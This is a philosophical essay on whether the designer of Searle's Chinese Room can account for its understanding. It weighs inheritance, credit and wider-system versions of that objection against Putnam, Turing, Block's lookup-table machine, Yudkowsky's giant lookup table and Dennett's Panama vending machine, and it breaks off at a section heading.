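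Ray Kurzweil makes the stronger claim that a system with the apparent capacity to understand Chinese would have to understand it. He assumes that good answers are sufficient for understanding, which is what Searle disputes. Searle's complaint that the systems reply begs the question is therefore justified against Kurzweil. It doesn't apply to Copeland, who denies only that the man's failure to understand Chinese proves that the room doesn't understand it. Showing that the room understands Chinese would require other evidence, perhaps about how its program works or how its symbols connect with the things they are supposed to represent.

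The systems reply also raises the question of where the system ends, and whether it could include the room's designer. The ledger counts as part of the system because the man couldn't answer without it. He also couldn't answer if the designer hadn't written the ledger, and the designer, unlike him, may know what the Chinese word for hamburger means.

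## Stating the designer objection and separating its versions

Searle says very little about whoever wrote the rulebook. In his story, the programmers get better at writing the rules until the Chinese answers pass for a native speaker's, and then they play no further part. The man in the room only applies the rules. Somebody else decided which characters should follow which, so it is natural to wonder whether Searle has overlooked the one person involved who might understand Chinese.

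The designer objection starts from that thought, but it has at least three versions. Two imply that the room, or some system including it, understands Chinese. The third implies that the room doesn't, which makes it an odd objection to Searle, since he agrees.

### Three arguments from one fact

The inheritance version treats intentionality as something that a maker can hand on:

1. Conscious designers pass intentionality on to what they make.
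2. A conscious designer made the room.
3. So the room has intentionality.
4. So the room understands Chinese, and Searle is wrong.

The credit version treats the room's success as somebody else's achievement:

1. Whatever the room gets right, it gets right because its designer wrote good rules.
2. If a thing owes its success to someone else in this way, the understanding behind that success belongs to the other person.
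3. So the room has no understanding of its own.

The wider-system version extends the systems reply until it takes in the author:

1. The system that answers in Chinese includes everything its answers depend on.
2. The answers depend on the designer, so she is part of the system.
3. The designer understands Chinese.
4. So the system understands Chinese.

All three arguments start from the fact that the room owes its abilities to its designer, but they disagree about what happened to her understanding. The inheritance version says she passed it on to the room, the credit version says it remained hers, and the wider-system version says she is part of the system and brings her understanding to it. Switching between versions can make the objection look stronger than it is, because a point in favour of one often counts against another. For instance, if the designer gave the room an understanding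 of its own, the credit version is false.

None of the three versions is a standard reply to Searle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts his critics into three main groups. Some argue that something other than the man may understand Chinese. Others say that a different system, such as a robot, could understand even if the room can't. The rest question Searle's claim that the man doesn't understand, or doubt that the scenario is possible. This classification doesn't depend on who wrote the program. The wider-system version could count as an unusual form of the systems reply, but the encyclopedia doesn't include the program's author in the larger system it describes.

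The idea behind the objection does appear in print, though. *Artefacts*, a passage in the textbook *Computers and Thought*, puts the status of man-made things at the centre of the debate between Searle's followers and his opponents. It reports the following argument. Computers and their programs originate in us, so their properties must derive from our purposes. Whatever a computer does, it ultimately does because people designed it to follow their instructions. Meaning is closely connected with having goals, and a computer has no goals of its own, so its symbols have meaning only when people interpret them. This would be true even if computers had been designing other computers for many generations, because people would still have made the first ones.

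Like the inheritance version, this argument starts from the machine's dependence on its maker, but it reaches the opposite conclusion. *Artefacts* rejects it. If chemists could one day synthesise human beings out of the same kind of tissue as ours, those people would presumably have pains, purposes and desires as we do, even though they were artefacts. *Artefacts* remains doubtful about ordinary computers because all they do is take in symbols, manipulate them and send them out again, which has nothing to do with their makers.

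Searle holds that the intentionality computers appear to have is entirely in the minds of their programmers and users. On his view, the machine has no intentionality and inherits none from them, so his claim is not an early statement of the inheritance version, though it is easy to misread as one. He makes the same point about information, which he locates in the eyes of the programmers and interpreters.

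Searle also writes that "in artifacts we extend our own intentionality", but only to explain why people find it natural to say that a door "knows" when to open, though the phrase sounds even more like inheritance. His position is therefore closest to the credit version, with two differences. He shares the credit between programmers and users, and he infers the machine's lack of understanding from the Chinese Room thought experiment rather than from the fact that it had a programmer.

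### What a letter inherits

Suppose a woman writes to her brother in Chinese to tell him that their father is ill. The letter is about their father because of what she had in mind and the words she chose. A conscious maker has successfully passed intentionality on to an artefact, but the paper still doesn't know that anybody is ill.

The fourth line of the inheritance version therefore doesn't follow from the third. The room can have intentionality in the sense that a letter or an encyclopaedia has it, without understanding anything. To reach the conclusion, an inheritance theorist needs a further premise, perhaps that a thing understands its symbols if it has inherited a meaning for them and can use them to hold a conversation. That would exclude the letter, but it makes the ability to hold a conversation the difference between understanding and not understanding. The defenders of strong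 AI were already claiming that a program could supply that difference, so Searle's objection to them would apply unchanged.

What designers pass on is also less clear than it looks. The philosopher Seumas Miller (2005), in *Artefacts and Collective Intentionality*, writes that designers and users "impose intentionality on artefacts". He means that somebody gave the artefact its shape and size on purpose, and that when it does its job, somebody intends that to happen. A screwdriver has intentionality imposed on it in both ways, but it isn't *about* screws. The inheritance version needs intentionality in the sense of aboutness, and it seems plausible partly because "intentionality" can also suggest being made with an intention.

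An example from Miller might encourage an inheritance theorist. Robinson Crusoe makes a tool for opening coconuts and wrongly decides that it could never work. Friday finds it and opens coconuts with it, but he believes that he never succeeds because Crusoe has given him hallucinogenic drugs. Nobody thinks of the object as a working coconut opener, yet it is one. Design can evidently leave something in an object that remains even when nobody recognises it. In this case, however, design leaves a shape that cracks coconuts. The inheritance theorist would have to show that it can leave an understanding of Chinese in the same way.

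The designer is also a doubtful source for the room's borrowed meaning, which comes mostly from Chinese speakers in general. Miller discusses Searle's later view that a chair can do its job because of its physical properties, whereas a coin is money because a community accepts it as money. Words seem more like coins. Suppose the designer had privately decided that the Chinese word for "hamburger" should stand for a bishop in chess. Readers outside the room would still learn from its answers that a man did not eat his hamburger. The word had its meaning before the designer was born, and she can't change it by thinking about something else while she writes the rules.

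Suppose we set all this aside and grant the inheritance version's claim that the room understands Chinese because a conscious designer made it. Searle would then be wrong about the room, but he could still be right to reject strong AI, the claim that running the right program is enough for understanding. If the room's understanding depends on its having had a conscious designer, the same program without one would not produce understanding, so running the program is not enough, as Searle concluded.

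### Putnam's apples

The letter shows that inherited meaning isn't understanding. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam, in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), argues that a machine doesn't even inherit reference from its programmers. He considers a machine that can converse competently in a test like Turing's but has no sense organs or limbs. Its only connection with the apples it talks about is through its programmers, who have seen and eaten apples and used what they knew to write the program.

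Putnam thinks this connection is much too weak. Exactly the same machine could have existed in a world without apples, though that is extremely unlikely. He gives more weight to the machine's insensitivity to whether there are any apples now. If every apple disappeared tonight, it would talk about them tomorrow just as it did today. He concludes that the machine isn't referring to apples at all, however much its programmers know about them.

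An inheritance theorist can answer that many people are in the same position. A prisoner in a windowless cell would go on talking about apples for years after they had vanished, and her word "apple" would still refer to them. Putnam could reply that her use of the word is connected with seeing, picking and eating apples, even if the walls prevent her from doing so for now. She would have something to say if she were shown an empty orchard, whereas the machine has no way of noticing anything.

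That reply works for the prisoner, but it works less well for words whose objects the speaker has never met. Nobody alive has seen a dodo, yet people can talk about dodos by relying on others who did see them. Putnam had argued in 1975 that he could refer to elms although he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, because other English speakers could tell them apart. I think the best question an inheritance theorist can ask him is why the machine can't borrow from its programmers if he can borrow from botanists. He could answer that he borrows the word as someone who already speaks a language, perceives trees, and means to use "elm" as the botanists do, and that the machine would have to do something comparable for itself. But if that is the answer, the programmers' acquaintance with apples doesn't settle whether the machine can refer to apples, because that depends on whether the machine is able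 to borrow the word from them.

The inheritance theorist could also retreat to claiming only that the machine's sentences are about apples, as the sentences in a cookery book are. Putnam's argument is compatible with a reader learning about apples from a printout. This position is safe, but it only likens the machine's output to the letter again.

### Who gets the credit

The credit version is older. In the 1840s Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever we know how to order it to perform. Her remark is familiar today mainly because Turing (1950) quoted it and tried to answer it.

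Lovelace was writing about originality, though, and the credit version is about understanding. To get from one to the other, we would have to add the premise that whatever originates nothing understands nothing. That seems false, because a translator needs to understand a novel's plot even though she originated none of it.

Turing first answers Lovelace by agreeing with Douglas Hartree, who pointed out in 1949 that her statement doesn't rule out a machine that thinks for itself. The evidence available to her gave her no reason to expect one. Turing adds that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any such machine, if one is possible.

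He then considers the stronger claim that a machine can never do anything really new. He asks whether anyone can be certain that his own original work "was not simply the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". This part of his reply bears most directly on the credit version, because it applies the same standard to people. If learning from teachers meant that people had no understanding of their own, hardly anyone would understand anything.

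Another form of the complaint is that machines never take us by surprise. Turing says that they surprise him very often, usually because he has done his own calculations in a hurry. He expects his critic to answer that such surprises come from a creative mental act on Turing's part and "reflect no credit on the machine". This is very nearly the credit version, except that the credit goes to an onlooker instead of the designer. Turing replies that being surprised requires just as much of a creative act when the surprise comes from a man or a book. He is right, but the example of a book limits what his reply can show. Books often surprise their readers without understanding anything, so a machine's power to surprise is not evidence that it understands.

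Turing's explanation of why people think machines can't surprise us is more useful. He says they assume that anyone who learns a fact sees all its consequences at once, an assumption he calls false, though useful in many circumstances. He had put a small program on the Manchester computer that replied to one sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the next. Even someone who knew the rules of such a program would have to work through them to find out what it would print.

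The room's designer may have written every rule without knowing every answer. Suppose someone passes in a story about a family quarrel over a piano, and the room answers ten questions about it correctly. The designer deserves credit for the rules, but she doesn't understand the story, because she has never encountered it. If anything in the room understands the story, that understanding isn't hers. If nothing does, the credit version's conclusion is true, but the reason can't be that the understanding belongs to her instead.

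Roger Schank, whose programs provoked Searle's paper, comes close to the credit version in a commentary published alongside it in 1980. He accepts that none of his group's programs could yet be said to truly understand. He then asks whether the brain understands, considered as a lump of matter full of chemical reactions and electrical impulses, and compares its activity to the shuffling of Chinese symbols. But he admires the person who wrote the rules for Searle to follow, whom he describes as a linguist well worth hiring who understood in a deep sense how Chinese works.

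Schank credits the writer of the rules with understanding, but he doesn't argue from this that a program could never understand anything. He considers it an empirical question whether programs will ever understand in the fullest sense, which includes empathy and feeling. The understanding he credits to the writer consists in finding the system behind the symbols. This is a linguist's knowledge of a language, which differs from a speaker's. Most native speakers of Chinese couldn't write down the rules they follow, and a linguist might work out much of the grammar of a language he can barely speak.

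The general principle in the credit version fails in a more ordinary case. A girl learns Chinese from one teacher, who supplies every word she knows, chooses every exercise and corrects every mistake. While her teacher is asleep, she reads a story about a man who storms out of a restaurant, and she understands that he did not eat his hamburger. We might give the teacher all the praise for the girl's Chinese, but we would not say that the teacher is the one who understands the story.

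A defender of the credit version can point out that the girl could already think before her lessons began. Her teacher added a language to an existing mind, whereas the designer had only paper and ink to work with. This difference is real, but it is a difference between the girl and the room themselves. If the room lacks a mind that could take in the lessons, that is why it doesn't understand Chinese. The designer's contribution is then irrelevant, since the girl's teacher may have contributed just as much.

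### Putting the author in the system

The suggestion that the designer belongs to the system comes from informal discussion. In *The Giant File Room* (2019), a blogger who writes as Wyrd Smythe describes a clerk who matches each incoming Chinese message to a record in an enormous set of files and sends out the reply. The clerk looks up complete replies, whereas Searle's man follows rules to produce them. Smythe thinks the systems reply has a point, because we ought to consider the room as a whole. For him, that includes how the room came to exist, and therefore "The Designer of the file system".

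Smythe says that any understanding the room reflects is the designer's, and that the room itself is a mindless lookup system. He accepts the main premise of the wider-system version but draws the conclusion of the credit version, not that the system understands Chinese. In a footnote, he imagines asking the room whether it has conscious experiences. He suggests it could truthfully answer "no" on its own behalf or "yes" on behalf of the designer. That both answers could be true is a sign that there are two subjects, and that putting them in one system hasn't made them one understander.

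The wider-system version needs them to be one, or at least needs the designer's understanding to count as the system's. It assumes that if a part of something understands Chinese, the whole does too. This is equivalent to the Part-Of principle, that if the whole doesn't understand Chinese, no part of it does, which Searle relied on when he had the man memorise the rulebook. Copeland's objection to that principle therefore counts against the wider-system version as well. Accepting the principle also gives Searle what he needs to defeat the ordinary systems reply. The principle is unattractive in itself too, because a bus with a Chinese speaker on board doesn't understand Chinese.

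The premise that the designer is part of the system is no better. The room's answers depend on both the ledger and the designer who wrote it, but in different ways. The room couldn't answer without the ledger, but it would go on answering if the designer died, because the man consults the ledger at every step and never consults her. It seems reasonable to count as parts of the system only the things it uses while answering, and to treat the designer as part of its history. Otherwise, it's hard to see why we shouldn't also include her Chinese teacher, the inventor of paper, and everyone whose use of the language gave the characters their meanings, since the answers depend on them too.

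Suppose the designer died ten years ago. This morning somebody passes in a story about a flood that happened yesterday, and the room answers questions about it. If the system understands the story because the designer does, then a dead woman understands a story about yesterday's flood. One could say that the system extends through time and still includes her, as a nation might include its past citizens, but this shows at most that one of its members used to know Chinese, since she died before the flood and never knew about it.

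Assuming the designer is alive doesn't help much, because she may be on holiday and know nothing of today's conversation. The answers also don't express her thoughts. When the room answers Cole's question about breakfast, it reports neither the designer's breakfast nor the operator's. If she sat in the room and read every message as it arrived, someone there would understand the conversation, but her understanding wouldn't depend on the operator following the rules.

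Under his post, Smythe told a commenter that the room is just an extension of its designer. The commenter asked why people aren't then just an extension of natural selection, which designed them. Smythe replied that people certainly are more than that, because they evolved into creatures that learn, work things out and have experiences. That's a sensible answer, but it relies entirely on what people are like now, so a machine that had those abilities could give the same answer about its own designer.

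### A designer who knows no Chinese

The designer needn't be fluent in Chinese, although the examples so far have assumed she is. A programmer who speaks only Portuguese could write a procedure that contains no rules about Chinese. The procedure repeatedly predicts the next character in a vast library of Chinese writing, compares its prediction with the actual character, and adjusts itself. Eventually it produces a set of rules for answering questions in Chinese, which somebody prints out and gives to the man in the room. The programmer can't read the library, the questions or the answers.

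Turing had proposed something similar in 1950, partly to save labour. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, and he estimated that sixty people working steadily at that rate might, in fifty years, produce a machine able to pass his test, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". He suggested instead writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that the child's brain would turn out to be like a new notebook, with little mechanism and plenty of blank sheets. In Turing's proposal the experimenter still judges how well each child machine learns. The Portuguese programmer doesn't know enough to do this and has to rely on the library instead.

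On the inheritance version, the room should get its grasp of Chinese from its designer, but she has none. She did intend the machine to answer in Chinese, so the room is a product of her intentions in Miller's sense. An inheritance theorist might add that she meant its symbols to mean whatever Chinese speakers mean by them. That seems enough to give the answers a meaning, just as a page of Chinese poetry has meaning even if the printer who set it can't read it. But the inheritance version requires the meaning to come from her own mind, and here it doesn't.

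The theorist would do better to say that the intentionality comes from the people who wrote the library, who were conscious and knew what they were writing about. This is a good account of where the meaning came from, but it gives up the claim about designers, since none of those people designed the room and most had no idea that anyone would ever build one. The room has received a very large number of written symbols from them, and whether it understands those symbols is as open a question as before.

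The credit version is weaker. The programmer can take credit for a brilliant learning procedure, and so for the room's success, but the understanding behind its Chinese answers can't be hers, because she doesn't understand them. This differs from the pupil's case, where the girl understands Chinese even though her teacher deserves the credit. A defender could say that the programmer understands learning, much as Schank's linguist understood how the language works. That may be true, but it wouldn't let her work out from the Chinese story whether the man ate his hamburger.

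Her procedure also weakens one of Searle's contrasts between minds and programs. Mental states, he writes, are literally a product of the operation of the brain, whereas the program is not in that way a product of the computer. That is true of a rulebook that somebody wrote and then loaded into a machine. But in the Portuguese programmer's case, the computer's own operation produced the rules for Chinese, and no person wrote them. Searle could reply that the learning procedure still came from outside, and that the computer has only produced more syntax. He may well be right about the syntax, but that point concerns what kind of thing the rules are, and it would apply equally if a fluent speaker had written them by hand.

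This case is a problem for the wider-system version. Adding the designer to the system was supposed to add someone who understands Chinese, but here it adds a second person who doesn't. The only Chinese speakers left to add are the people who wrote the library's texts. There may be millions of them, many will be dead, and the living ones don't know that the man in the room has been asked a question.

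## Telling a stored answer from a computed one

The Portuguese-speaking programmer can't claim the understanding behind her room's answers, because she can't read them. A designer who wrote out every answer in advance has a much stronger claim. Imagine a mathematician who prints a table of the products of all whole numbers up to 50, and a clerk who uses it to tell callers that 37 times 48 is 1,776. The clerk only looks up the answer, which the mathematician worked out, perhaps years ago. The credit version, which assigns any understanding behind the room's answers to its designer, would be most convincing if the room looked up stored answers in this way.

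### A machine that replays its programmers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block extends the idea of such a table to conversation. He argues against the view that intelligence, by which he means having thought or reason at all, is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. He imagines a large team of programmers listing every conversation that people could type in an hour in which at least one party always talks sense. To make the replies convincing, the programmers might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

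When somebody types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations on its list that begin with that sentence, picks one at random, and types the next line. When the person responds, it finds conversations that begin with those three lines and types the fourth line from one of them. The list covers anything a person might type, so the machine always has a sensible reply. Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence it exhibits is that of its programmers.

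Block credits the programmers because, if the machine makes a clever pun, one of them thought of it as a reply in that exact conversation, and his colleagues could say who. He compares the machine to a two-way radio, which also produces sensible replies without being intelligent. But the person at the other end of a radio has to hear the question, whereas the programmers finished their work before the conversation began. Block adds that a person who understands only English could do what the machine does by memorising replies in Chinese.

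Block doesn't think that being programmed in itself rules out intelligence, though his argument sounds like the credit version. He considers the objection that his reasoning would apply to any intelligent machine, and he denies that it relies on a principle that broad. If people ever make an intelligent machine, he expects them to do it by giving it ways to learn and solve problems. Its intelligence would then be its own, just as ours is our own even if our parents worked hard to produce it. He credits the programmers in this case because they thought of the replies themselves.

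In a footnote, Block imagines that the same machine came about through a cosmic accident, without any programmers. He thinks it would be just as unintelligent, because it would still only be searching a list. The programmers' intelligence explains why the replies are good, but not why the machine lacks intelligence. The credit version wrongly infers that the room has no understanding from the fact that the understanding belongs to somebody else.

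### How large the table would have to be

If the people outside the Chinese Room use only 3,000 different characters, and each message is exactly 100 characters long, there are 3,000^100 possible messages, or about 10^348. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so a table that stored one entry on every atom would cover only one message in 10^268.

Most of those messages are gibberish, and a single reply asking the sender to try again could handle all the gibberish. But even if only one string in 10^200 made sense, 10^148 would remain. These figures cover only the first message. A machine that only looks things up can take account of earlier remarks only if it has a separate entry for every possible conversation so far. With two messages from outside, there are about 10^695 possibilities.

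To avoid counting gibberish, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber bases his count of conversations on how predictable English is. In calculations that accompany *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber 2014), he assumes that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries about five bits of information. At that rate, each extra second of talk multiplies the number of likely conversations by about 100,000. He then imagines a memory the size of the universe that stores one bit in every Planck volume, a unit of space far smaller than an atom. It could hold enough replies for about 37 seconds of conversation. A universe ten times as old, with ten times the radius, would add just over half a second.

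Signals also take time to cross such a memory, which reduces the limit to about 27 seconds. For a memory with a radius of one mile and a more realistic density of a terabit per cubic centimetre, Shieber calculates a limit of less than six seconds. His assumptions about the information in speech could be off by quite a lot without making a table for an hour-long conversation possible.

Block knew that his machine was too big to build, and estimated that an hour's conversation would need 10^1500 strings. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence. Anyone who defines intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly has to count everything with that capacity as intelligent, including machines that nobody could build. This is a good answer for his purposes, but it doesn't help a defender of the credit version, who needs the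 designer of an actual room to have thought of its answers beforehand. The designer can't have done so for more than a tiny fraction of the messages the room might receive.

A rulebook that fits in a room must therefore use the same rules for many different messages. One simple way to do this is to give evasive replies. Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, which imitated a psychiatrist, responded to any remark about a father by asking something like what else came to mind about him. It also stored sentences containing the word "my". If a user had typed "My boyfriend made me come here", ELIZA could respond to a later remark it had no rule for by asking whether that had anything to do with her boyfriend making her come there. Weizenbaum wrote the template for that question without knowing anything about the boyfriend.

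Even ELIZA, which Block considers totally unintelligent, could produce sentences its author had never thought of. Block suggests that a machine with a fairly small table and some similar tricks might do as well as most people in a long test, since most people would get bored and ramble.

But asking about somebody's father doesn't answer whether the man in the restaurant ate his hamburger. To answer questions about an unfamiliar story, the rulebook has to combine details from that story, and the answer will often be one the rulebook's author never thought of. In a seventeenth-century passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Test* quotes, Descartes calls reason "a universal instrument" and says that a machine's organs need a particular arrangement for each action. He concludes that no machine could, for practical purposes, have enough organs to deal with everything that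 happens in life. He was right about machines that need a separate part for every occasion, as a lookup table does, but a machine that repeatedly applies a few general rules doesn't have this problem.

### Asking where the table came from

In *GAZP vs. GLUT* (Yudkowsky 2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, considers a "giant lookup table" that reproduces everything a person would say and do. He thinks philosophers should ask how such a table could come to exist. Almost every possible table would produce rubbish, so one that talks like a person is extremely improbable, and something must explain it. Yudkowsky is writing about consciousness, but much the same reasoning applies to understanding.

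Suppose somebody fills in a table at random, and each entry has one chance in 1,000 of being an acceptable reply, which is very generous for random characters. The chance that every entry in a 1,000-entry table is acceptable would be one in 10^3,000. For a table covering the 10^348 possible messages, the chance would be one in a number written as 1 followed by 3 × 10^348 zeros.

Yudkowsky considers how such a table might have arisen. Most obviously, somebody could have taken a detailed specification of a human brain and computed its response to every possible input. In that case, the table contains talk about consciousness because a conscious process produced the entries. Alternatively, somebody could have generated every possible table and picked one whose responses sound human, but then whatever picked it was probably conscious. Yudkowsky says that when we trace talk about consciousness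 back far enough, we generally find consciousness. He compares the table to a mobile phone, which transmits such talk only because there is a person on the line.

This is plausible as a claim about causes, and the Chinese Room makes it more plausible. Nothing about the shape of the character for "eat" makes it mean eating. If the answers in a table consistently use the character correctly, that almost certainly comes from some contact with people who use it that way. Those people are speakers of Chinese, but the designer need not be one of them.

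A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay points out that conscious beings had no conscious source. Chance produced the first living things and evolution produced conscious ones from them, so consciousness doesn't require a conscious origin. The commenter concludes that it requires either some process of selection or enough time for luck. Yudkowsky's improbability argument still holds, but great improbability shows only that some process probably favoured good answers over bad ones. To show that this process was a mind, he needs further evidence, such as the way the table follows the conventions of a human language.

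Yudkowsky's argument doesn't support the idea that the mind that caused the table is now in it, and he says outright that the consciousness isn't in the table. The table is evidence of a mind in the way that a footprint is good evidence that somebody walked on a beach, which doesn't require the footprint to contain a foot. His comparison with a phone obscures this, because the person on a phone is listening and thinking during the call. Another commenter asks about someone who creates the table and then promptly dies. The table would go on giving the same answers with nobody on the line. Yudkowsky's argument therefore doesn't help the inheritance version, on which the room understands because its designer passed her intentionality on to it.

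Yudkowsky also considers a table that arises by pure chance. He first replies that the improbability now comes from the philosopher who specified this table and no other. That explains why we are discussing the table, but it doesn't answer whether the table would be conscious. He eventually says that, in his opinion, it wouldn't be, because there must be more to consciousness than inputs and outputs.

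A commenter objects that two physically identical things can't differ in consciousness because of how they were made. This objection would be strong if Yudkowsky thought that only the computed table was conscious, but he is better read as holding that neither table is conscious and that only the computed one has a conscious cause. He denies that consciousness is in the computed table, although he invites the other reading by saying that it is no more a "zombie", a being that behaves like a human without being conscious, than a phone is. Block also concludes that neither table is conscious, but more directly, by looking at how they work.

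Some people think that even Block's machine might have a mind. *Re: Implementation*, a mailing-list post by Hal (1999), reports the roboticist Hans Moravec's view that a table is as conscious as the program that generated it, because it contains enough information to reconstruct the program. Hal doubts that it does, since a program might have thoughts it would never reveal in conversation. Even if the program could be reconstructed from its answers, that wouldn't show that it is still running. A detective can work out a murderer's reasoning from the evidence he left without the evidence itself doing any reasoning.

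The computer scientist Drew McDermott argues in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013) that the table could be an "optimized" version of a program that models a human mind. Automatic rules for transforming programs could produce it, so nobody would have to think up the replies. He concludes that we should grant the table whatever mental states we would grant the original program. He also thinks people dismiss the table too quickly because they look only at the simple lookup procedure and ignore the table as a whole.

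The multiplication table counts somewhat against McDermott. A procedure for multiplying could generate the table automatically, but looking up 1,776 still isn't multiplying 37 by 48. He could answer that a mind is more like a pattern of responses than a procedure, though that is close to the view Block was attacking. Whether McDermott or Block is right, McDermott's example is a problem for the credit version, because if a program generated the replies, no programmer thought of the pun. The understanding behind the pun might be in the table, might have been in the original program, or might never have existed, but it wasn't in the head of the person who wrote the rules for turning the program into the table.

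### Cases the designer could not have answered

Someone judging an actual room can test whether it handles cases that its designer neither foresaw nor could have answered. To rule out foresight, the judge should invent the cases after the rulebook is finished. She might make up a card game for five players, describe twenty hands, and ask who wins each. The game's rules determine each winner, so a vague or evasive reply counts as wrong. Random guessing would get all twenty right about once in 95 trillion attempts.

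The designer might have found those questions easy, though. A defender of the credit version could say that the room is only carrying out reasoning she had already mastered, as a pocket calculator does for its engineers. The judge also needs questions too hard for the designer. For example, the designer may never have been able to follow a legal document. The judge passes in a newly written contract for a ship's cargo and asks who bears the loss if the ship sinks, then gives the designer the same contract and question. If the room keeps getting such questions right and the designer keeps getting them wrong, the understanding behind the room's answers isn't hers.

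The designer could always have reached the room's answer by following her own rulebook by hand. This shouldn't count, because the man in the room does the same thing without understanding Chinese. The judge needs to know whether the designer could have answered from her own grasp of the contract.

A room can pass this test with somebody else's help. Block describes Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones lets the first grandmaster move, makes the same move against the second, and copies the second's reply back to the first. He learned the trick from a comic book, whose author foresaw none of the moves and presumably couldn't have found them. The moves come from the grandmasters, not from Jones or the comic's author. Passing the test rules out the designer as the source of the answers, but the judge must also check that nobody else is supplying them. This is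 easy when the source is two chess players in the next room, but much harder when the system was trained on other people's writing.

Failure can also be hard to interpret. A room that can't answer questions about this week's news may just have an old rulebook, and Block points out that an intelligent Robinson Crusoe couldn't answer them either. The judge should therefore put everything needed for the answer into the question, and look at a range of answers rather than one. Most adults know by heart that 7 times 8 is 56 but have to work out 47 times 83, and reciting the first doesn't show that they can't multiply. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagines replacing a table's entries with computation a few at a time, and asks where consciousness would begin. There may be no sharp boundary, but the test doesn't need one, because it only measures how far the system can go beyond what its designer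 knew.

If the room passes, the credit version fails for those answers. Either something about the room understands the contract, or nothing does.

Searle would choose the second option, and nothing in the test would force him to change his mind. He means his argument to cover any program, including one that computes its answers and would pass every test a judge could devise. An adding machine gives correct totals for sums that no engineer thought of, and Searle doesn't credit it with understanding. People who picture the man leafing through a book of ready-made replies are picturing Block's machine, which makes Searle's conclusion easier to accept than it should be.

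Passing the Turing test might still be evidence of understanding. Mitchell Porter (1997), in *Re: PHIL/AI*, another mailing-list post, compares the test to putting a thermometer in a liquid. Rising mercury gives us reason to believe that the liquid is hot, although being hot isn't the same as making mercury rise. This comparison is hard to extend to the Chinese Room. We can check thermometers against other signs of heat, but people who disagree about whether a program can understand anything have no agreed way to check a test of understanding.

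Block doubts that computing the answers is always enough. He describes a machine that imitates a person by calculating the path of every particle in her body. It could answer questions that nobody had foreseen, perhaps for decades, without storing any replies. If she were a philosopher, the machine would say what she would say, but Block thinks it would be calculating the paths of particles, not doing philosophy. He admits that he hasn't fully argued for this. Unlike Searle, he holds that some systems that work by manipulating symbols are intelligent, even when a person inside does the manipulating. When he denies that such a system is intelligent, his reason is that its states don't affect one another in the way our mental states do.

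## Changing who made the system while keeping how it works

Ned Block denies that his particle-calculating machine does philosophy, but his reason does not depend on who built it. The designer objection implies that the builder matters. A direct test is to compare two systems that work in the same way, one with a conscious designer and one without, and ask whether only one of them could understand. Most of the cases philosophers have invented, however, change something else along with the maker, usually the material or the system's past.

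### Searle on man-made machines

Near the end of his 1980 paper, Searle asks whether a man-made machine could think. He thinks the answer is obviously yes if people could build one with a nervous system sufficiently like ours, with neurons, axons and dendrites, because "if you can exactly duplicate the causes, you could duplicate the effects." He also allows that Martians might have intentionality although their brains are made of different stuff. He treats this as an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could happen without chlorophyll.

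Searle also accepts what he calls the many mansions reply, which holds that researchers will eventually find out which causal processes intentionality needs and build devices that have them. His only objection is that the reply turns strong AI from a precise claim about programs into a label for whatever artificially produces thought. Someone who thought that having a designer ruled out understanding would also object to the idea that researchers could build a device that understands.

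His answer to the combination reply is even clearer. This reply describes a robot whose computer simulates every synapse of a human brain and whose behaviour is indistinguishable from a person's. Searle agrees that we would find it "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit such a robot with intentionality, until we learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour. In his example we built the robot, so we know from the start that it has a designer, but he doesn't treat that as a reason to deny it intentionality.

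Searle's argument against the room doesn't depend on its having a designer. If the rulebook had come together by chance, the man would still not know what the symbols meant, and Searle's verdict would be the same. He would also have said that a designed machine could understand if it had the brain's relevant causal powers.

The word "relevant" is the weak point. Searle says that anything capable of producing intentionality must have causal powers equal to the brain's, and he admits that he means this to be trivial. It means only that a thing must have the power to produce intentionality in order to produce it. That is enough to show that, on his view, having a human maker doesn't disqualify a machine, but it gives an engineer no way to tell whether her machine has intentionality.

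### The coin machine that went to Panama

Dennett reaches a similar conclusion about makers from a very different starting point. He begins with a vending machine, which Dennett and Haugeland (1987) use in *Intentionality* to illustrate derived intentionality. When someone inserts an American quarter, the machine enters a physical state Dennett calls Q and accepts the coin. Some metal slugs also put it into Q, and we call those cases mistakes. But Q has an equally good physical explanation whether a slug or a quarter caused it. Accepting a slug counts as a mistake only because the people who designed, built and use the machine want it to accept quarters.

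Suppose somebody ships the machine to Panama. Standard vending machines can't distinguish American quarters from the Panamanian quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984, because American mints struck those coins from the same stock. In Panama, going into state Q is now the right response to a quarter-balboa, and an American quarter is now a kind of slug. The meaning of Q has changed, although nothing inside the machine has.

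According to Dennett and Haugeland, when the change happens depends on why the machine is there. If the local Pepsi franchise-holder chose it because it could detect quarter-balboas, its first acceptance of one is correct. If it arrived by mistake, its first acceptance means nothing until somebody notices that the machine is useful.

The example is a problem for the inheritance version of the designer objection. The American engineers still mean Q to indicate quarters, but in Panama it indicates something else because a soft-drink seller wants it to. Even in a device this simple, the designer's intention doesn't fix what a state means once other people find a new use for it.

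Philosophers who believe in original intentionality can accept nearly all of this, since they would say that the coin machine's states have only a borrowed meaning. Dennett counts Searle and Fodor among them. They disagree with him about people. A man called Jones looks out of his window and thinks he sees a horse. He is then taken to a distant planet where a different species, the schmorse, looks just like a horse. When he sees one, does he wrongly think that it is a horse, or rightly think that it is a schmorse? The believers in original intentionality hold that there is a fact about what Jones is thinking, even if nobody can discover it. For Dennett, Jones is a much more sophisticated coin machine. What his state means depends on what it is for, and if that leaves two answers open, no further fact decides between them.

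### A robot that guards its sleeping builder

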